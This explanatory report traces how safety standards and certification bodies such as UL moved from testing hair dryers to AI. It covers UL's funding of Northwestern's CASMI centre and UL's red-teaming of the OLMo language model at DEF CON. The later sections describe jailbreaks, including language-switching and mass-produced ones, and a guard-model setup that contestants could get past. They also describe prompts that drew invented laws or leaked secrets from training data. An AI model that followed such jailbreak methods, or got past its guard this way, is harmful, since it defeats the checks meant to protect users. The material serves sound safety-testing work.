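# Standards and certification bodies in AI safety: funding research, testing systems and deciding what is safe enough

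## How standards, certification and safety research fit together

Boilers, ships, lifts and electrical appliances can kill people, and in most countries someone other than the maker checks many of them before they go into use. The long-established organisations that do this work include Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in the United States, Lloyd's Register in Britain, the TÜV companies in Germany and Austria, and BSI, the British national standards body. Between them, they write safety rules, test products against them and issue certificates. In recent years they have also collectively begun to fund university research on AI safety, write tests for AI systems and certify the systems or the companies behind them. It is an open question how much of a method developed for boilers and wiring applies to software that learns from data.

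### The vocabulary

A *standard* is a published document that sets requirements or methods, usually agreed on by a committee of interested parties such as makers, buyers, laboratories and officials. Most standards are voluntary until a law, an insurer or a large customer requires them. Committees need *safety research* to learn how a product harms people, how often it does so, and which measurements could distinguish a dangerous product from a safe one.

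ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, gives official definitions of the remaining terms. It defines *conformity assessment* as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". An assessor compares a thing with a list of specified requirements, so even a flawless assessment will miss any hazard the list omits.

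The type of assessment depends on who carries it out. A check by the maker is a first-party assessment, and its result is a *declaration*. A check by a buyer, or by someone acting for users such as a consumer group, is a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the object as a user. Only a third party can issue a *certification*, a statement that the object meets the stated requirements. A check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts for the maker and under the maker's control. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, suggests independent testing where the market demands it or where the risks of non-compliance are high.

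Certificates also differ in what they cover, and people easily confuse the types. A product certificate covers a thing, such as a model of kettle. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes. It does not measure how well the organisation's products perform, so a company with a certified quality system can still sell a bad product. A personal certificate covers an individual's competence, such as a welder's.

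Certifiers are themselves checked through *accreditation*, in which a higher authority formally recognizes that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent. Under European Union law, each member state has a single national accreditation body. The EU also has a class of certifiers called *notified bodies*, which carry out assessments required by EU law.

### One product through the chain

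The hand-held hair dryer is a good example because the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, documented it at length. In most dryers, a fan blows air across a bare, live wire, and people use dryers beside baths and basins. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) gives 110 reported electrocutions from dryers in contact with water between 1980 and 1986, nearly 16 a year. Before the stricter rules came in, CPSC's *Some New Hair Dryers Offer Improved Electrocution Protection When Immersed In Water* estimated the toll at 17 deaths a year, about ten of them children under ten.

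To address this, engineers needed a quantity to measure, and they used leakage current. If more current flows into the dryer than flows back out, the difference is going to ground by some other route, possibly through a person. A circuit interrupter in the plug can compare the two flows and cut the power when they differ by more than a few thousandths of an ampere. The customary safety level of 5 milliamperes is older than the experiments people now usually cite for it. In those experiments, Charles Dalziel measured the "let-go" current, the most a person can take and still release the wire. His subjects were mostly young and healthy, so his data left it uncertain how well the level suits small children, who made up more than half of the deaths CPSC estimated.

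The requirement went into UL 859, UL's standard for household grooming appliances, in two stages. From October 1987 a dryer had to be safe under water only when its switch was off, which a watertight switch could achieve. Reported deaths fell to about ten a year, which was still too many. From January 1991 makers had to construct the dryer "to reduce the risk of electric shock" when plugged in and immersed, whether the switch was on or off. *Standards for Hair Dryers Put Safety Measures in Place to Prevent Electrocution*, from UL's standards-writing arm, ULSE, says dryers still needed this protection because older homes may not have the protected sockets that the US electrical code had required in new and renovated bathrooms since 1975.

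A clause about reducing risk is too vague for a laboratory to test. The testable limit comes from a separate standard for the component. The current edition, UL's *Appliance Leakage-Current Interrupters* (2026), requires the interrupter to trip when the current to ground reaches a value between 4 and 6 milliamperes. A limit of this kind is a *pass criterion*, the rule a scheme uses to decide that the evidence of safety is enough. It is one of many such criteria. The related standard for salon dryers (UL, 2012) includes a test of how fast an immersion detector trips and dozens of other tests, including ones for humidity, tipping over, cord flexing and the permanence of the tag on the cord.

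Committees argue over such details for decades. In 2021 Ray Borrego of Helen of Troy, a consumer-products company, proposed making the interrupter's automatic self-test optional because he was worried about reliability. Lee (2021), writing for CPSC's staff, opposed the change because critical parts fail and owners may not press the test button regularly. But Lee was willing to let the certification laboratories suspend enforcement temporarily while UL looked into the fault.

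Once a dryer has passed, the maker may put the certifier's mark on it. The certifier doesn't have to be the organisation that wrote the standard. When CPSC counted, UL's directory listed 16 suppliers of dryers that complied with UL 859, and the directory of Intertek, a competing certifier, listed 42 more. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, oversees Intertek, and OSHA's *Intertek Testing Services NA, Inc* sets out the scope of Intertek's recognition site by site.

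*Follow-Up Service Terms* (2024), a contract from the testing and certification company UL Solutions, allows a manufacturer to use the mark only if it consents to later inspections. According to UL Solutions (2023), field engineers visit the factory, normally unannounced, take a random sample from the production line and check it against the requirements of the original certification. Without this repeated checking, officially called *surveillance*, a certificate would show only that one sample met the requirements on the day it was tested.

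Reported deaths from hair dryers in water fell from 91 in 1984–1990 to 12 in 1991–1997 and one in 1998–2004, according to a staff analysis sent to CPSC's commissioners (Falvey, Chao and Pollitzer, 2010, *Substantial Product Hazard List*). The standard was not the only cause. Protected sockets were spreading, warnings about baths had gone out in the early 1980s, and the decline began about when the weaker 1987 rule arrived or slightly before, which is too early for new dryers to have replaced old ones. But electrocutions from consumer products in general fell by only 36% between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, while those from dryers in water fell by more than 90%. The staff concluded that the standards seemed to have played a major role, and the comparison strongly supports that conclusion, even though the database was never a complete count of deaths.

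CPSC, the regulator, was the last to act. By 2011 it estimated that over 95% of hair dryers on sale complied with the UL standards, and it ruled that any dryer without built-in immersion protection presents a "substantial product hazard", which made a voluntary clause effectively compulsory.

### Who pays, and the rules on impartiality

Governments, insurers, charities and manufacturers all fund research. Employers generally pay for the time their staff spend on standards committees, which favours interests that can afford to send people, and publishers earn money by selling the standards. Manufacturers normally pay for testing, certification and factory inspection. The US National Academies describe independent laboratories as testing products "as a service to the manufacturer". Certifiers usually pay fees to the bodies that accredit them, so from testing to accreditation, the party being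 examined usually pays its examiner.

The rules on impartiality are meant to make this arrangement workable. ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes *independence*, which is freedom from another's control, from *impartiality*, which is objectivity about the outcome and can also be understood as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A certifier that no client controls is independent, but it may not be impartial if it wants the client's business next year.

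Two further standards set out detailed duties, ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems. A product certifier may not design, make or sell what it certifies. Neither kind of certifier may act as a consultant on what it will later judge, and the people who make the final decision must not have carried out the evaluation or audit. Certifiers must also identify and manage threats to their impartiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1 counts the client's fee as such a threat, though neither standard forbids charging one.

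*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal scholars object to leaving the assessment of risky AI systems to private bodies under contract to the providers. Jacobs and the other writers work for Germany's accreditation body, but write in their own names. There is evidence from factory audits and medical devices on how far payment biases verdicts in practice.

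### Where the inspection bodies came from

In older industries, the people who stood to lose from an accident often paid for inspection and testing. Customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed what became Lloyd's Register in 1760, so that merchants and marine insurers could learn a ship's condition before risking money on it. Boiler owners in Mannheim founded an inspection society in 1866, after an explosion at a local brewery, and such societies grew into the TÜV companies. William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, opened the laboratory that became UL in Chicago in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, for whom electric wiring was a new and poorly understood cause of fires. All of these bodies had to do research from the start because there was little or nothing to inspect against, and nobody could write a rule for a boiler plate or a fuse without first learning how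 it failed. UL's early laboratory tested devices that stopped, resisted or often started fires. It published its first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, only in 1903, and added a labelling service with regular inspections in 1906.

### Why AI is hard to certify

The hair dryer is an easy case for this system. It has one main electrical hazard, a physical quantity that tracks that hazard, and an industry that CPSC's staff described as mature, with few new entrants and little innovation. An AI system such as a chatbot has none of these advantages.

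An engineer can open the dryer's plug and find the part that provides its protection, but no inspector can yet predict what a language model will do from the billions of numerical values that training has adjusted to fit a mass of text. Laboratories therefore have to ask the model questions and count the bad answers. Suppose a laboratory asks 1,000 questions and sees no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 0.003. The result is thus compatible with three failures in every thousand uses, or 3,000 a day for a system that answers a million questions daily. This estimate holds only if the laboratory's questions resemble the ones users will ask, and a user who is trying to provoke a bad answer will not ask typical questions.

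ISO/IEC define *validation* as confirmation that something suits "a specific intended use". A hair dryer is used to dry hair, but the same language model may draft a letter, explain a drug dose and write code within an hour. An assessor must therefore either examine only a few uses or certify a narrower product built on the model. One response is to ask the developer for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

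Surveillance after certification is also harder for AI models than for appliances. A factory inspector compares today's dryer with the one that passed. A developer may retrain a model or change its instructions many times a year, often on its own servers where users cannot see it, and a small change can alter behaviour that nobody thought to retest. Somebody then has to decide how much change invalidates a certificate, and there is no obvious threshold for a system whose parts do not correspond neatly to its behaviour.

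The hardest problem may be that there is no agreed measure of harm. The weak 1987 dryer rule was corrected because people kept dying and death certificates recorded how. When an AI system gives a misleading medical answer or a hiring tool marks down good candidates, there is no unit like the milliampere to measure the harm and seldom an official record of it, and the injured person often never finds out. People also disagree about which answers are harmful. A committee can still write a pass criterion under these conditions, but it will have trouble learning that the criterion was wrong.

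Drug regulators face some of the same difficulties. They too rely on sampled evidence about a system that nobody fully understands, and they manage it with large trials and years of follow-up, at great expense. The difficulties are reasons to look closely at the evidence behind an AI certificate before deciding whether to dismiss it.

Most of that work can be done by asking who pays, what the assessors examine (a model, a finished application, or a company's procedures), what the pass criterion is, and what stays unexamined. The hair dryer case shows why the last question matters even when a standard succeeds. CPSC's 2011 update found no new deaths from dryers in water, but it listed five other deaths from 2008 and 2010 that the immersion clause did not address: four from fires that began when a dryer ignited a couch or a mattress, and one from the heat of a running dryer.

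## Underwriters Laboratories and Northwestern University: a safety organisation funds AI research

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which published a standard for fire doors in 1903, is now three organisations. Two are non-profits: UL Research Institutes carries out and funds research, and UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) writes the standards. The third, UL Solutions, is a publicly traded company that sells testing, inspection, certification and advice. In 2022 UL Research Institutes began funding a centre at Northwestern University, just north of Chicago, to work out how to judge the safety of machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from data.

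### Where the money comes from

Until 2022 one non-profit, Underwriters Laboratories Inc., did both the research and the standards work and owned the testing business. In February of that year Underwriters Laboratories (2022) announced a $1.8 billion commitment to safety science and a second non-profit to take over standards and public advocacy. The money was a special dividend from the testing subsidiary, which manufacturers pay to examine their products. According to UL Solutions' *President's Letter*, the company completed the payment in 2022 to its shareholder, UL Standards & Engagement, as an endowment, a fund that an organisation normally invests so that it can spend the returns. Both accounts come from inside UL, and neither shows how the money was divided between research and standards.

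AI research receives a small part of this. The 2022 plans also covered fires, batteries and people's exposure to hazards in their environment. UL pledged $7 million over three years to the Northwestern centre, about 0.4% of the $1.8 billion. A yearly comparison is fairer. If the non-profits spent 4% of the endowment each year, they would spend $72 million, and the centre's average of $2.3 million a year would be about 3% of that.

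Chris Cramer, UL's chief research officer, explained the reorganisation in UL Research Institutes' *2022 Progress Report* (2023) as a way to let each part "focus on what it does best". The three bodies are legally distinct, but UL Standards & Engagement holds all the UL Solutions shares that carry ten votes each. That gave it about 98% of the votes when the company went public and about 94% after later share sales. The body that writes UL's standards therefore controls a company that earns fees by certifying products against them. Competitors such as Intertek also earn fees from these standards, which weakens but does not remove the incentive to write rules that benefit UL Solutions.

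The organisations also share some of their leaders. Elisabeth Tørstad and George Williams were already trustees of UL Research Institutes when UL Solutions added them to its board in 2023. The two non-profits have shared a chief financial officer, Christina Fisher, since July 2026, as UL Research Institutes (2026) announced.

One clear advantage of this structure for AI research is that a funder financed by a past dividend doesn't need an AI company's goodwill to pay for next year's grants. That may change somewhat, because UL Research Institutes (2026) created a senior post, also in July 2026, to "accelerate external funding".

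### The centre at Northwestern

UL and Northwestern began working together in 2020, with an exploratory project to map how machine learning affects human health and safety. On 15 February 2022, Underwriters Laboratories (2022) announced a larger partnership, the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI). UL's Digital Safety Research Institute, launched that same month, would supply $7 million and expertise. Northwestern would host the centre, and the two would jointly lead its research and operations. Kristian Hammond, a Northwestern computer scientist, became the director.

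The first projects started in the spring of 2022 at six universities. CASMI made a second round of awards in November, after an open call for proposals. Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the round provided $2.2 million for eight projects at seven institutions, with each project eligible for up to $275,000 over two years. The total equals eight maximum grants, so every project appears to have received the full amount. About $137,500 a year supports a small academic team but wouldn't equip a testing laboratory, which CASMI didn't set out to build.

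Cramer, who was also acting head of the UL institute, said at the launch that the partners had to develop tests to incorporate equity into machine learning. This went well beyond UL's traditional subject, since people disagree far more about equity than about the danger of electric shock.

### The evaluation framework, applied to police patrols

CASMI's main methodological idea is to separate the facts about a system from the judgement of it. In the fact-finding phase of its evaluation framework, assessors establish what data the developers used and how they sourced and altered it, which algorithms they applied and how, and how they designed the system to interact with its users. In the evaluation phase, assessors ask how those features affect the goals and values of the field in which people use the system. The advantage is that people who disagree about whether a hospital or a police force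 should use a piece of software can still agree on what data goes into it.

CASMI's *Projects* lists a project under Hammond to refine the framework on predictive policing. The most developed application is *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*, by the philosophers Purves and Jenkins (2023). UL deserves only part of the credit, because the US National Science Foundation supported the work with two awards. CASMI also contributed, and the project benefited from an earlier UL gift to Northwestern.

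These systems use records of past crimes to forecast where more crime is likely, so that police can send patrols there. Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, is one of the best-known. Northwestern Engineering's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data-Driven Policing* (2023) cites a public database that lists 196 US law enforcement agencies as present or past users of predictive policing. That count includes software that makes forecasts about individuals as well as places, but Purves and Jenkins deal only with places.

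An assessor starts with the data. Duncan Purves warns that a system that uses only crime records, especially arrests, can produce feedback loops that fall hardest on minority communities, even if nobody collected the records in a racially biased way. Suppose, for example, that two districts have 100 offences a month each, and 60% of the patrols happen to go to the first. If officers record offences accurately but in proportion to their presence, the records will show three offences in the first district for every two in the second, and a forecast based on them will wrongly show more crime in the first. Software that allocates patrols according to those records will keep the 60–40 split indefinitely, and software that sends every patrol to the top-ranked district will widen the gap.

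The facts about the algorithm come next, including what it forecasts. Some companies have refused police requests to predict nuisance offences such as loitering or drug possession. That choice matters because records of these offences depend heavily on where officers look for them.

The assessor then looks at how officers use the forecasts. Some of these systems track how long a patrol stays in an area. Many departments follow a rule of thumb called the Koper curve, under which officers patrol one spot for no more than 15 minutes. Purves points out that developers could fairly easily stop giving officers credit when they stay longer. Such a design decision can limit over-policing without changing the forecast.

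After establishing the facts, the assessor considers the goals of policing. For Purves and Jenkins, the core goal is to prevent crime and disorder, and arrests are only one means to it. On that view, a rise in arrests would be poor evidence that the software works. The assessor should ask whether the patrols prevent crime more effectively than anything else the officers might have done, and whether the people the department polices see its methods as legitimate.

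Purves and Jenkins change the order of CASMI's scheme, putting goals and values before the collection of facts. I think their order is better, because nobody can collect all the facts about a system, and an assessor who hasn't yet asked what policing is for has no particular reason to check whether the data consists of arrests.

The report by Purves and Jenkins makes 63 voluntary recommendations to developers, police departments and community advocates. Some are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An auditor could check patrol logs against the 15-minute rule. The auditor could also confirm that a company had hired a chief ethics officer, as the report recommends, but would learn little about the patrols from this. The recommendation to keep revisiting metrics for bias, transparency and explainability sets no limit on acceptable bias, so it gives a certifier no pass criterion.

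Purves and Jenkins also assume that police will go on using these systems. They concede that an evaluation should ideally begin before anyone adopts the technology, by asking whether it will benefit society, but departments had already been using it for over a decade. They neither recommend nor oppose a moratorium, but they add that if developers and police cannot meet the recommendations, it may be wrong for police to adopt the software. This conclusion goes further than a product certificate normally does, since a laboratory testing a product does not usually ask whether people should do what the product is made for.

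### Trying to measure harm

CASMI researchers also developed a Human Impact Scorecard, intended "to assess and to demonstrate an AI system's impact on human well-being". Northwestern Engineering gives no further description, and without the scorecard's items, their weights or a passing score, readers cannot tell whether two assessors would give the same system the same marks. A related project under Ryan Jenkins explored methods for quantifying impact.

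Hammond's examples show how hard the task is. In Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?*, he describes a phone that suggests replies to text messages. A user who accepts "yes" a few times soon does so out of habit, and gradually makes fewer decisions about what to say. Hammond does not call this a crisis, but he counts it as a way AI can diminish people, and it is hard to imagine a test that would detect it.

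CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-day workshop the centre held in July 2023, where 32 scholars from universities, industry and government discussed the problem. Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan, who organised the workshop with CASMI, called safety "fundamentally a measurement problem". Much of the discussion concerned two properties of a good measurement. A measurement is *reliable* if it gives the same answer when repeated, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Measurements of a hair dryer's leakage current, for example, are both.

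Software that claims to read a job candidate's personality does much worse. Mona Sloane, a sociologist at New York University, described an audit in which two such tools each assigned different personalities to the same person depending on whether they processed a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. This is a failure of reliability, which a tester can detect without any theory of personality. Sloane's deeper objection was about validity, since psychologists dispute the idea of personality that the tools rely on. Even if a vendor made the two results agree, the tool might still measure nothing relevant to the job.

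Remi Denton of Google presented a study of a different problem, which was not a CASMI project. Researchers asked 56 people with disabilities to talk to chatbots. The participants found that the chatbots overemphasised physical disabilities and a wish to be "fixed". Asked for a story about a disabled person completing a task, one chatbot wrote about a man with no legs who succeeds as a comedian and buys himself two new legs. The participants thought the story tragic and over the top, though a filter for abusive words might well pass it. In a second study, people with knowledge of Bangladesh, India and Pakistan found that image generators failed to recognise common subjects from South Asian folklore and produced Western images when asked for a genius at work.

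These studies raise a practical problem for anyone writing a standard. If the verdict depends on who is judging, the choice of judges becomes part of the test method, and a committee would have to specify the panel as carefully as UL specifies a test voltage. Otherwise a company could look for a lenient panel.

### What the projects studied and found

CASMI lists 16 distinct projects. Most of them concern how a system treats its users, or the quality of the data behind it.

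| Subject | Projects, with lead researchers |
|---|---|
| Data | Bias in data (Pradhan); stability of data pipelines (Stoyanovich); tracing where data came from (Cafarella); road safety conditions (Thebault-Spieker) |
| Models | Whether explanations survive adversarial examples (Gilpin); risks passed on by large pre-trained models (Li) |
| People using the system | Stress in pregnancy (Maia Jacobs, Alshurafa); recommendations for people with mental illnesses (Chancellor); manipulative interface design (Choffnes, Wilson); decisions in social work (Holstein); tutoring for people with low literacy (Iacobelli); assistive robots (Argall); describing human situations to machines (Zhang, Gergle) |
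| Judging impact | Scenarios of future effects (Diakopoulos, Helberger); predictive policing (Hammond); quantifying impact (Jenkins) |

The projects cover unfair treatment, manipulation, bad advice to vulnerable people and poor decisions by professionals who rely on software. Physical injury, UL's traditional subject, appears mainly in the work on roads and assistive robots. No project is about criminals who use AI to attack computers or make weapons, or about AI agents that act outside their instructions. The closest is Sharon Li's proposal to trace how unfairness and unreliable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs pass from models such as BERT and GPT-3 to the versions that developers adapt for many purposes. The selection was reasonable for awards made in 2022, but it leaves out most of what now worries governments about the most capable models.

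Kenneth Holstein's project at Carnegie Mellon University addresses a problem that certifiers of AI will meet repeatedly, which is that software can score well on a test without predicting what its users care about. Developers train software to help social workers predict what people will do, using past cases labelled with an answer, such as whether someone's behaviour was harmful. That answer is often only a rough proxy for what social workers care about, so a test that scores the software against those records rewards it for predicting the proxy. Holstein's team set out to study how experienced workers combine the software's predictions with their own knowledge, and presented findings in Delft in November 2023.

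Northwestern Engineering reports that the first group of projects examined the unreliability of personality tests in hiring, probably the same audit that Sloane described. It says the projects also developed a framework for better stress tests of autonomous vehicles and found gaps in road safety data by comparing rural and urban areas. CASMI's *News* adds that researchers built a Wikipedia-style tool in 2024 that communities can use to assemble data for evaluating AI. It also reports that people looking for mental health information go back and forth repeatedly between search engines and social media. These public accounts show that the grants produced research, but they give no sample sizes or error rates, and they don't show how large the effects were or whether anyone has replicated them.

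The personality audit is the result a standards committee could most easily use. A laboratory could give a hiring tool two documents about the same person and fail the tool if the scores differed by more than a set amount. Someone would still have to choose that amount, and passing would show only that the tool was consistent.

CASMI has also encouraged work on the lack of official records of harm from AI. In January 2024 it gave a paper award to Christina Walker, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University for a database of political deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of political figures and events. Such a database helps document one kind of AI harm, to a small extent as death certificates documented deaths involving hair dryers, but it can include only the fakes that somebody noticed.

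### From research to standards, and after the first three years

Under the 2022 plan, UL Standards & Engagement was to turn the findings of safety science into "practical and measurable standards". It is unclear whether it has done this with any of CASMI's research. The announcements of the centre's launch and second round of grants, and the project list, name no UL standard that uses a CASMI result. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a committee can use research without a press release. UL 3115, UL's document on products that contain AI, would be the natural place to look for one.

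The original three years of funding would have ended in early 2025, a few months after the two-year grants made in November 2022 ended. In November 2024 the centre won a Chicago Innovation Award, and UL Research Institutes' *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award* describes it as funding projects at about ten universities. The newest item on CASMI's news page is from December 2024, though an undated page still calls the centre a project "sponsored by UL Research Institutes". There is no clear public evidence that UL renewed the funding. These facts fit equally well with a partnership that continued with less publicity or one that ended but left its website up.

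In September 2022, Jill Crisman succeeded Cramer as head of the UL institute behind the partnership. On 2 November 2026, UL Research Institutes (2026) announced the appointment of Kevin Dixon, whom it called "a recognized leader in AI safety", as vice president and executive director. The institute pays for research at universities and has also tested an AI system itself, the language model OLMo.

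## Underwriters Laboratories and the OLMo language model: a public test of an AI system

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research organisation in Seattle, makes the language model OLMo, short for Open Language Model. Many developers let outsiders see only a model's answers, but Ai2 also publishes OLMo's training data, code and intermediate versions, so an assessor can look for the cause of a bad answer. In the summer of 2024, Ai2 began working on safety testing with UL's Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI). According to UL Research Institutes' *Truly Open Large Language Model Safety Partnership Launches*, DSRI intended to "red team" current and forthcoming versions of OLMo, which means attacking the model to find its weaknesses. The partners hoped to make "independent assessment before product releases" central to safety practice. The announcement sets no pass criterion and does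 not commit Ai2 to holding back a version that does badly.

The best-documented result of the partnership is a contest called Generative Red Team 2. The AI Village, a volunteer group, hosted it in August 2024 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas.

### Why a flaw needs a written intention

Software companies have long paid hackers "bounties" for reporting vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can exploit. The practice fits language models badly. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, point out that a model refusing 99% of the prompts likely to draw a toxic answer will still produce billions of toxic answers. If each counts as a vulnerability, a company might have to disclose every one separately, even if they share one cause.

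The organisers asked for reports of *flaws*. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent is what the developer wants the model to do, and scope covers the model's limits and known faults.

AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* suggested testing the model on planning a scuba dive, among other uses. Suppose a diver asks a model to plan two dives in an afternoon, and the plan leaves too little time at the surface between them. If the developer has published only scores on general tests, the diver can call this a flaw and the developer can reply that nobody offered the model as a dive planner, because there is no statement to compare the plan with. If the developer has written that the model plans dives correctly 99 times in 100, the diver can request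 several hundred plans and count the errors. If the developer has written that nobody should plan dives with the model, the bad plan no longer counts as a flaw, but it is just as dangerous to a diver who hasn't read the warning.

Developers usually describe a model in a document called a *model card*. These cards tended to give test scores without stating intended uses, so DSRI and Ai2 wrote a new one for the contest. It presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model and set out what to expect from WildGuard, a second model that screens for harmful requests and answers. One of the card's numerical claims was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a prize-winner's account from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

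The organisers deliberately put claims in OLMo's model card that the model could not meet, and left other information out, so that contestants would have flaws to find. The number of flaws the contestants found is therefore poor evidence of how safe OLMo was compared with other models.

### Two days in Las Vegas

Contestants typed prompts into a web page or wrote programs to send them in bulk. Anyone who thought they had found a flaw sent a panel of Ai2 and DSRI staff a report arguing that the model's answers contradicted its model card. Under AI Village's *Rubric*, the panel considered whether the report showed a violation of the card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the contestant had gathered enough data in a sound way. A report that justified a change to the card earned a bounty.

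According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The paper does not give the number of accepted reports, but the full bounty was $500, so at most 14 reports can have earned it.

The organisers changed the rules during the contest. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, they raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 tier for a single prompt that made the model violate its card. They then judged every report again and paid at least 20 bounties. Most were for *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the safeguards miss it. Contestants could mass-produce these, so the panel made them ineligible for the $50 tier from the second day.

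McGregor and colleagues follow one contestant, a security engineer, through these changes. He was frustrated when the panel rejected his single prompts. The $50 tier helped, but he was frustrated again when jailbreaks were excluded. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures. He finished with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early small payments. That is plausible, but he could also talk to the judges in person, unlike someone who reports a flaw through a company's web form.

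### How much evidence a report needs

The panel had a good reason to reject jailbreaks that worked. As AI Village notes, if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 tries to find a failure. A single failure therefore gives the developer no new information, so the contestant has to show that failures are more common than the model card allows or follow a pattern it omits.

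If a contestant tests the claim of 95% refusals with 20 toxic questions and the model answers three, the developer could blame chance, because a model that refused exactly 95% of the time would do at least this badly in about 8% of such trials. If the contestant asks 200 questions and the model answers 30, the failure rate is still 15%, but a model with a 95% refusal rate would do at least this badly less than once in a million trials. These calculations assume that the contestant chose the questions fairly and that each is a separate test, so 200 rewordings of one clever question would be much weaker evidence.

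The contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, so contestants could not hide the cases in which the model behaved well. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The software gave contestants no way to label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their classification in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider labelling the most powerful feature that future organisers could add.

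The CSET writer, who won the prize for best single submission, asked OLMo to summarise laws that do not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" in Nevada. OLMo produced a bill number and a description. The writer reported eight such prompts, with statistics on how often each succeeded. The judges asked for 20 different prompts, and the writer supplied 12 more. DSRI and Ai2 then added a warning to the card that OLMo might give professional advice by accident and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

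The report mainly exposed a gap in the contest's own model card, because Ai2 had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation that the contestants did not see. McGregor and colleagues claim that the new warning makes responsible users substantially less likely to repeat such harms. They offer no evidence about how many users read model cards, and rewriting a card does not change the model.

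### The bottlenecks in judging

McGregor and colleagues compare each report to a scientific argument and each decision to a small peer review. With 200 reports to review over two eight-hour days, the panel would have less than five minutes for each. To save time, the judges made the quickest checks first, and they sent most reports back at that stage as insignificant. The most common fault was giving only a single example of a failure the developers already knew about. The judges also explained to contestants what a good report looked like.

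The judges' expertise was another constraint. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on the user's reasons for asking, or on local law and custom. The judges also sometimes had to work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. According to CSET, they had difficulty grading submissions in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day the organisers required English. This made the work manageable, but it excluded flaws that appear only in other languages. The CSET writer's first bounty had been for a jailbreak that switched between languages.

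While reading the reports, the panel discovered that the contest's version of WildGuard was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent it back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, rather than returning a fixed refusal, and OLMo could fail to follow that instruction. The contestants did not know this. Some of their jailbreaks therefore resulted from how the two models were connected, which a test of OLMo alone would have missed. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document how the whole system performs.

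They also recommend that developers rely more on listing the uses a model is fit for, instead of claiming general competence and adding exceptions as people find problems. This is closer to how a safety case works. They add that a company that cannot judge reports about some use should consider prohibiting that use. Following this rule would be expensive for a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot.

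### The vendor as judge

The panel was designed to play the part of a vendor deciding whether to fix a flaw or disclose it, so the DSRI staff on it represented the developer. McGregor and colleagues describe DSRI as Ai2's "affiliated safety assessment organization". The contestants were outsiders, but the verdicts were not third-party assessments in ISO/IEC's sense, because the developer took part in making them.

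A vendor that judges reports against its own card can avoid an embarrassing finding by rejecting the report or by promising less in the card. To address the first danger, Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to hear appeals. They argue that a vendor should not have sole authority to recognise a flaw, especially when nobody else can verify it. The panel could also examine confidential data that the vendor would not show to the person reporting the flaw. At DEF CON the organisers were to hear appeals, and volunteers helped contestants argue their cases. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later described this as mediation by an independent panel. That overstates the independence of the process, since the vendor's panel made the first decision and the people hearing appeals had helped to set up the contest.

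McGregor and colleagues treat it as normal for a vendor to run its own reporting programme, but they do not think such programmes are sufficient. They want legal protection for independent testers even where a vendor has no programme. Nine of the paper's 13 authors worked for Ai2 or UL, so its favourable view of the process is partly a self-assessment. The contest was also an easy test of a vendor's fairness, because Ai2 was promoting its openness and had little to lose by amending a card. A company facing a lawsuit or a release date would have much stronger reasons to reject a report.

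### Incident records and leaked phone numbers

The contest organisers encouraged participants to look for ideas in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Two of its entries concern lawyers who filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The Responsible AI Collaborative, whose partners include CASMI, maintains the data. According to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*, DSRI's role is to continue developing the database's software and to use the records in its own research. The database has collected thousands of reports since 2018, but it draws on news coverage, so it cannot show how often a harm occurs.

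DSRI also ran a more conventional study of OLMo. In *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) compared how often two releases reproduced email addresses, phone numbers and secret access keys from the code in their training data. They tested for accidental leaks with ordinary programming and mathematics tasks, and simulated an attack by asking the models to complete pieces of the training code with the sensitive item removed. They ran each prompt ten times on each model and counted a leak if any attempt produced the information.

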